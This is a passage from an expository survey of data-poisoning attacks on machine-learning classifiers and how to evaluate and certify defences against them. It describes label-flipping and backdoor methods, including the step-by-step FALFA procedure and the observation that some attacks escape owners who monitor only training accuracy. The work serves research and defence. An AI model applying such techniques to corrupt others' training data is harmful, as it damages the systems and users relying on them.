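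Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied this effect with real data and optimised attacks. They argue that experiments with fixed hyperparameters make learning algorithms look more fragile than they are, because an owner's best settings change with the amount and kind of poison. They assume a white-box attacker and an owner who has a small, trusted validation set. Three choices then depend on one another:

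- The learning algorithm chooses the weights that minimise the penalised loss on the poisoned training set.
- The owner chooses λ to **minimise** the resulting loss on the trusted set.
- The attacker chooses the poison to **maximise** the same loss.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues copy training examples, flip the copies' labels and replace clean examples with them. The training set therefore stays the same size, and their poisoning rate is the poisoned share of it. They then move the poison points along the gradient, as in the earlier two-level attack on SVMs, but they also move λ in the direction that lowers the validation loss, which the earlier attack did not do.

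Calculating these directions exactly would mean training the model to completion each time. Their method instead trains for a limited number of steps and works backwards through them to estimate the effect of each poison feature and hyperparameter. The computing time for these estimates hardly depends on the number of hyperparameters, whereas trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as that number grows.

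In their experiments on logistic regression and neural networks, a fixed λ made the model fit the data poorly even without an attack if it was too high, and left the model vulnerable to attack if it was too low. Choosing λ on the trusted set gave good results with and without poison, and the chosen value rose with the number of poison points, as in the small example. The group's earlier, more limited study, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), had already argued that attacks which ignore hyperparameters overestimate the attacker's power.

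The argument depends on the trusted set. Ordinary cross-validation takes its validation examples from the same poisoned data as its training examples, so the owner may choose the settings that fit the poison best. Stronger regularisation doesn't always help, either. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention earlier results by Koh's group suggesting that it can sometimes make outlier detectors less effective. Their own search isn't guaranteed to find the worst attack, so a retuned model could suffer more damage than their experiments show.

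Fixed settings are reasonable if the classifier's real owner wouldn't retune it. But the resulting accuracy figure applies only to that situation, so it shouldn't be compared with one from a study that retuned at every poisoning level. Aryal and colleagues used standard settings and tuned little. Dunn and colleagues used the same settings for both datasets and all poisoning rates, and attribute their lower accuracy on UNSW-NB15 to settings that suited the other dataset better. Part of the difference in accuracy between the two datasets may therefore be due to tuning.

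### Data preparation and single runs

Data preparation can change a model's accuracy before any attack. Suppose a malware detector scales file sizes to between zero and one. If the largest training file is 10 MB, a 3 MB program becomes 0.3. If the owner scales the test files separately and the largest is 5 MB, the same program becomes 0.6. A decision tree that splits at 0.4 would then send the training and test copies of the program down different branches. This kind of mismatch could explain the odd test results in the malware study, although Aryal and colleagues describe scaling the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

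They also dropped files with more than half of their values missing and filled the remaining gaps with column averages. Other studies handle missing values differently, which can change the effect of poisoning. For example, an attacker who inserts extreme values can shift a column's average and therefore every value that the owner fills in for that column.

Reported accuracies also differ by chance. Khan and Abusaqer tested on 2,000 images. For a classifier that is 84% accurate, the random choice of 2,000 test images gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference between two such results from separate test sets has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so classifiers that score 83% in one study and 85% in another could easily be equally accurate.

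A large test set removes only this part of the uncertainty. The malware study had about 32,000 test files, enough to reduce the standard deviation to roughly 0.2 points. The SVM's test accuracy still fell from 92.03% to 66.99% at 10% flips, then rose to 75.39% at 20%. Aryal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the poison not being targeted at the model's weaknesses. Logistic regression, a similar linear method, showed no recovery, falling from 92.33% to 83.26% and then 77.58%. They trained each model only once at each level, so we can't tell whether the SVM's swing came from the poison, an unlucky run or a fault in the test. Repeating the runs with different random flips would have helped to separate these explanations.

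### Different measures with the same name

Khan and Abusaqer use "success rate" to mean the share of triggered images assigned to class 0, while Suciu and colleagues use it to mean the share of attempts on a chosen target that succeed. Paracha and colleagues define it as the share of poisoned examples misclassified, but their printed values don't match that definition and look like relative falls in accuracy.

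Suppose flipped labels lower a decision tree's accuracy from 90% to 72%, which is a drop of 18 points and a relative fall of 20%. If the tree memorised every flipped label, it would misclassify 100% of the poisoned training examples. The "success rate" would then be 20% by the apparent calculation or 100% by the written definition. A 20% success rate for a backdoor would mean something different, because a backdoor might not lower ordinary accuracy at all.

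The printed success rates changed between publications too. For the perceptron on UNSW-NB15 at the 10% level, Paracha and colleagues give −0.4, which would mean that accuracy rose by 40%. Paracha's thesis gives 0.4 for the same result, which would mean a 40% fall. The thesis also drops the other minus signs in these tables. In both publications, the SVM and naive Bayes rows are identical to each other on all four datasets.

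Even the F1 score has several versions. The clean forest in the malware study had an F1 score of 0.70 with benign files as the positive class. With malware as the positive class, the same predictions would give about 0.89. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.79. Khan and Abusaqer report macro-F1, while Aryal and colleagues report the benign-class score but describe it as the malware-class score. Two studies could therefore report F1 scores nearly 20 points apart even if their classifiers performed identically.

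### Comparisons that still work

Classifiers trained on the same poisoned data and tested on the same test set can be ranked by accuracy, within the limits of chance. This holds even if some test labels are randomly wrong, because more accurate classifiers still score higher on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The order of test accuracies in the malware study is therefore more trustworthy than the accuracies themselves. The same is not true of the order of the accuracy drops, because each drop is the difference between a score measured with correct labels and one measured with partly wrong labels.

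If accuracy drops by 20 points for an SVM in one study and by 10 points for a random forest in another, that doesn't show that the random forest is safer, because the second attack may have been weaker. A carefully measured drop is still useful on its own as a lower limit on the harm that poisoning could do.

Readers can remove some differences by calculation. They can convert poisoning rates if a study gives the numbers of clean and poisoned examples, and accuracy drops if it gives the accuracy without poisoning. Removing differences in settings, features or the choice of which labels to flip requires a new experiment, preferably with a procedure that several groups share.

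Explanations that predict when damage should occur carry over best between studies. For example, the prediction that random flips do little harm to a linear classifier with enough data fits the results of Khan and Abusaqer and those of Butt and colleagues. The malware study is a third case. It had about 3,400 files per feature, and its logistic regression seems to have lost less than a point after allowing for wrong test labels.

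## Shared test procedures and proven bounds

The ranking of two classifiers can change with the poisoning rate, so Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed measuring performance over a range of attack strengths. The classifier's designer specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, simulates the attack at increasing strengths, and plots the classifier's performance at each. The plot, called a security evaluation curve, starts at zero attack strength, which gives the clean baseline.

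### Curves that cross

One example is an intrusion detector that learns what normal network packets look like and flags anything else. Its features are the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in a packet. An attacker can shuffle the bytes of an intrusion and send the result while the operator is collecting training data. Shuffling makes the packet harmless but leaves its features unchanged.

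Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained a detector, a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, on 20,000 normal packets and added attack packets until they made up half of the training set. They compared two values of γ, which controls how quickly a training packet's influence fades with distance. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 worked slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it worked worse once attack packets reached about 1% of the training set, because a high γ puts a narrow peak around every training packet, including the attacker's. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until attack packets exceeded 30% of the training set.

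The curves cross, so neither setting is better at every poisoning rate. Both curves come from one experiment, though, and curves from two different studies would still differ in their data, features and attacks.

### Neural-network attacks under one protocol

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, measured how much such differences matter for attacks on neural networks that classify images. They first reproduced four attacks in settings close to the original ones, then ran all four on the same tasks. The shared protocol used 1% poison, the same randomly drawn targets for every attack, and a limit of 8 out of 255 brightness levels on changes to any pixel. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, in percent, on CIFAR-10 photographs:

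| Attack | Original setting | Shared, network known | Shared, network unknown | Shared, trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Some choices in the original tests made the attacks look stronger. Three of the four attacks were tested on networks fine-tuned on images already used in pre-training. The tests also left out routine steps such as randomly flipping and cropping the training images. Adding those steps and switching to a more common training method cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%.

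The shared protocol didn't produce a single ranking either. A newer attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network, but only 2.3% against networks trained from scratch. Another, Witches' Brew, reached 26% in the from-scratch test. Each result for a known network comes from 100 trials, so the gap between 22% and 33% in the table could be due to chance.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also held the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the training set. Success rates changed with no consistent trend, and whether feature collision or convex polytope had the higher success rate depended on the training set size. Studies should therefore report the number of poisoned examples as well as their share.

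The benchmark has public code but covers only image networks. For linear classifiers, Suya and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, using four strong attacks at the same 3% poisoning rate on the same datasets.

### Attack libraries for classical classifiers

Two groups that use the same software at least run the same version of an attack. SecML has separate versions of gradient-based poisoning for different classifiers, including SVMs. Its tutorial fixes the random seed, so readers can generate the same 300 points and check the reported result.

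IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a larger library of attacks and defences. In a master's thesis, *A review of the "Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)"*, Habtamu Woldeyohannes (2022) tested version 1.5.1 on SVMs, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Most of the attacks were evasion attacks. The only poisoning attack with results was the 2012 gradient attack on SVMs, which the thesis lists as ineffective or incompatible for the three tree-based models.

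Ten poison images, used with 1,169 training digits, lowered the SVM's accuracy from 99.5% to 97.3%. The thesis reports that 15 poison examples, used with 315 census training records, lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.77. But the precision and recall printed beside those scores give F1 scores for the smaller class of 0.50 before the attack and 0.30 after it. The printed "F1" equals the accuracy, which can happen when software averages the score over all predictions. That figure alone doesn't show that the SVM found 40% of the smaller class before the attack and 20% afterwards. Sharing attack code does little to make results comparable if studies measure the damage differently.

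### FALFA on ten tables

Chang and colleagues ran four attacks on ten public datasets of tabular data, each at a 10% poisoning rate. One was their own attack, FALFA, short for Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack. Like ALFA, it looks for labels that the original classifier fits badly but a retrained one fits well. It is designed for classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, such as logistic regression and most neural networks. With this loss, the benefit of each flip can be calculated separately:

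1. Flip random labels up to the permitted number and retrain the classifier.
2. For each example, calculate how much retraining has raised the log-odds of the wrong label.
3. Starting from the original labels, flip those with the largest increases and retrain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the choice of labels settles.

Suppose the original classifier gives two legitimate messages each a 10% probability of being spam. After the first retraining, the probability is 40% for the first and 12% for the second. The log-odds have risen by 1.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so FALFA would flip the first message's label before the second's.

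It needed about two rounds on average. On the slowest dataset, FALFA took 22 seconds, ALFA took 406 seconds and the gradient-based insertion attack took more than two hours. The next table averages the accuracy drops over the ten datasets:

| Attack | Classifier attacked | Average accuracy drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | Neural network | 1.0 |
| FALFA | Neural network | 7.6 |
| ALFA | RBF SVM | 7.4 |
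| Gradient-based insertion | RBF SVM | 3.4 |

FALFA did far more damage than random flips to the same type of classifier, which is good evidence that it matters which labels are flipped. The near tie between FALFA and ALFA is less informative because they attacked different classifiers. The insertion attack added poisoned examples equal to 10% of the clean examples, so they made up 9.1% of the final training set.

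Chang and colleagues also compared accuracy on the poisoned training data with accuracy on clean test data. Random flips lowered both at a similar rate. FALFA and ALFA lowered test accuracy while the classifier still fit its training labels well, so an owner who monitored only training accuracy could miss the attack.

### Attacks and certificates as a pair

Even in a well-standardised test, an attack shows only that poisoning can reduce accuracy by at least the amount measured. A certificate proves that accuracy can't fall below a stated value, so the worst case lies between the two.

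Suppose a spam filter ignores the text of a message and predicts the majority label of the sender's past mail. All 73 training labels are correct, and so are the filter's predictions for 100 test messages. An attacker can flip ten training labels.

| Sender | Training messages | Flips needed to change the majority | Test messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | 6 | 30 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 23 |
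| D | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 39 | 20 | 17 |

In a simple attack, the attacker first picks the sender that gives the most errors per flip, then the best one that the remaining flips allow. The attacker picks A and then D, which causes 36 errors and lowers accuracy to 64%.

A certificate can be calculated by considering a stronger attacker who also benefits from incomplete attacks, so that four of the five flips needed for B cause four fifths of B's errors. This attacker does best by spending six flips on A and four on B, which causes 30 + 19.2 = 49.2 errors. The real attacker can't do better and can only cause a whole number of errors, so it causes at most 49, and accuracy can't fall below 51%.

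The worst case is therefore between 51% and 64%. Checking every combination shows it is 53%, when the attacker targets B and C. The simple attack's figure was 11 points too high and the certificate's was two points too low, but the owner couldn't have known either error without the exhaustive check.

The error limits that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated in 2017 for filtered SVMs work the same way. On real data the gap can be wide, as Suya and colleagues found for an unfiltered SVM classifying the digits 1 and 7.

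### Certificates from random label noise

The certificates for nearest neighbours and decision trees cover the ordinary versions of those classifiers. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) instead built a new classifier that is easier to certify. For each input, this smoothed classifier predicts the label that wins a vote among many classifiers, each trained on a copy of the data in which every label has been flipped with probability *q*. If an attacker has already flipped a few labels, the noisy training sets are still much the same on average, so a label that wins by a large majority will still win.

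If the winning label has a share *p* of the votes, the prediction is safe from any attack that flips up to *r* labels, where

*r* ≤ log(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) log(*q*/(1 − *q*))).

Rounding down gives the number of flips:

| Share of votes for the winner | Safe flips, *q* = 10% | Safe flips, *q* = 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 19 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 48 |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same majority but makes a large majority harder to reach. On complex datasets, Rosenfeld and colleagues had to use very little noise, so the guarantee requires extremely one-sided votes. With *q* = 0.01%, the formula certifies 23 flips only if the losing label's share of the vote is below 10⁻¹⁸⁴.

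Nobody could train enough classifiers to observe such a majority, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for any input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. Flipping a label therefore changes the score by a known amount, and a standard inequality puts an upper bound on the losing label's share without random sampling.

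The attacker in this study can choose a different set of training labels to flip for each test input, but can't change any features. On Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images, the smoothed classifier was correct and provably safe from 23 flips on 81.3% of test images. For an undefended model, 23 or fewer flips were enough to change the prediction on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, this certified accuracy was 50% for 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels.

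A classifier can have a strong certificate and still be of little use, because a filter that always answers "spam" is immune to every attack. Readers therefore also need the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack, which was 94.5% for the digits 1 and 7, compared with 99.1% for the undefended model.

### Exact answers for small training sets

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap completely by writing the attacker's changes, every step of training and the final test as a single mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 for a changed training example and 0 for an unchanged one.

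The solver tracks the best attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. It calculates the limit by allowing fractional choices, much as the imaginary attacker could benefit from part of sender B. It then splits the problem into cases until the best attack's damage equals the limit. If it runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

The attacker knows everything about the training process and may flip labels, alter features slightly or replace whole examples. The experiments used linear models and gave the solver an hour for each problem. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver found the provably worst attack for up to five label flips. With six or more flips, it ran out of time before closing the gap between the best attack it had found and the proven bound. There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five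 of 100 labels, and about 1.3 billion ways to flip up to six.

They also tested replacing 8 of 80 iris examples and changing 50 of 320 target values in a regression model of diabetes. In all these settings, faster certification methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy or similarly trivial results. Exact answers are therefore valuable, but so far they are possible only for very small problems.

The proofs also assume one random starting point and one order of the training data. In the perceptron example, changing the order alone changed how much damage a flipped label did, so an owner who retrains with a different order would need a new proof.

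### Bounds without a known training method

Gupta and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how the victim trains its linear classifier. They require a perfect fit and prove that finding the fewest label flips that achieve it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every dataset. Their program instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the number of flips needed.

For the lower limit, it divides the training data into small parts, solves each part exactly by mixed-integer programming and adds up the flips. The best flips for the whole dataset also work within each part, so the sum can't exceed the true number. For the upper limit, it adds many copies of the target with the attacker's label, trains a linear classifier, and counts the original training examples that this classifier gets wrong. Flipping their labels makes all the training data fit the classifier.

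The largest dataset used, Census Income, has 80,136 training records. The average lower limit was 87 flips and the average upper limit was 2,542, about 29 times as many. For around 85% of the test records, the lower limit was zero, so it gave no information.

Even a high lower limit doesn't certify an ordinary SVM's prediction. An SVM tolerates some training errors, so it may predict the attacker's chosen label after fewer flips than a perfect fit requires, or even before any attack. The upper limit doesn't guarantee a successful attack either. On Census Income, the corresponding flips worked for only 33% of targets.

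### Four certificates for one filter

Certificates can be compared only if they assume the same attacker. The filter that predicts from the sender's past mail has four different worst-case accuracies for ten poisoned examples:

| Attacker's capability | One attack on all test messages | A separate attack on each message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip 10 labels | 53% | 17% |
| Insert 10 messages | 76% | 47% |

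All four figures are exact. Insertion is weaker than flipping here because it leaves the correct votes in place, so changing B's majority takes ten insertions but only five flips. The right-hand column is lower because the attacker can use all ten changes again for every message. With ten flips, only sender E's 17 messages are safe.

On the Dogfish dataset, for example, Rosenfeld and colleagues could change almost every prediction of an undefended model with 23 label flips, chosen separately for each test image. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the best attack inserted 54 images and raised a linear SVM's error by only 7.9 points, because the same inserted images had to cause all the errors. The two models also used different features, so we can't tell from these results which is more robust.

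Some guarantees against one attack also cover weaker attacks. If a prediction is safe from any change to ten training examples, it is also safe from ten label flips. Accuracy guaranteed against a separate attack on each message also holds against a single attack on all of them. But the 76% accuracy guaranteed against ten insertions doesn't hold against ten label flips, which can lower the same filter's accuracy to 53%.
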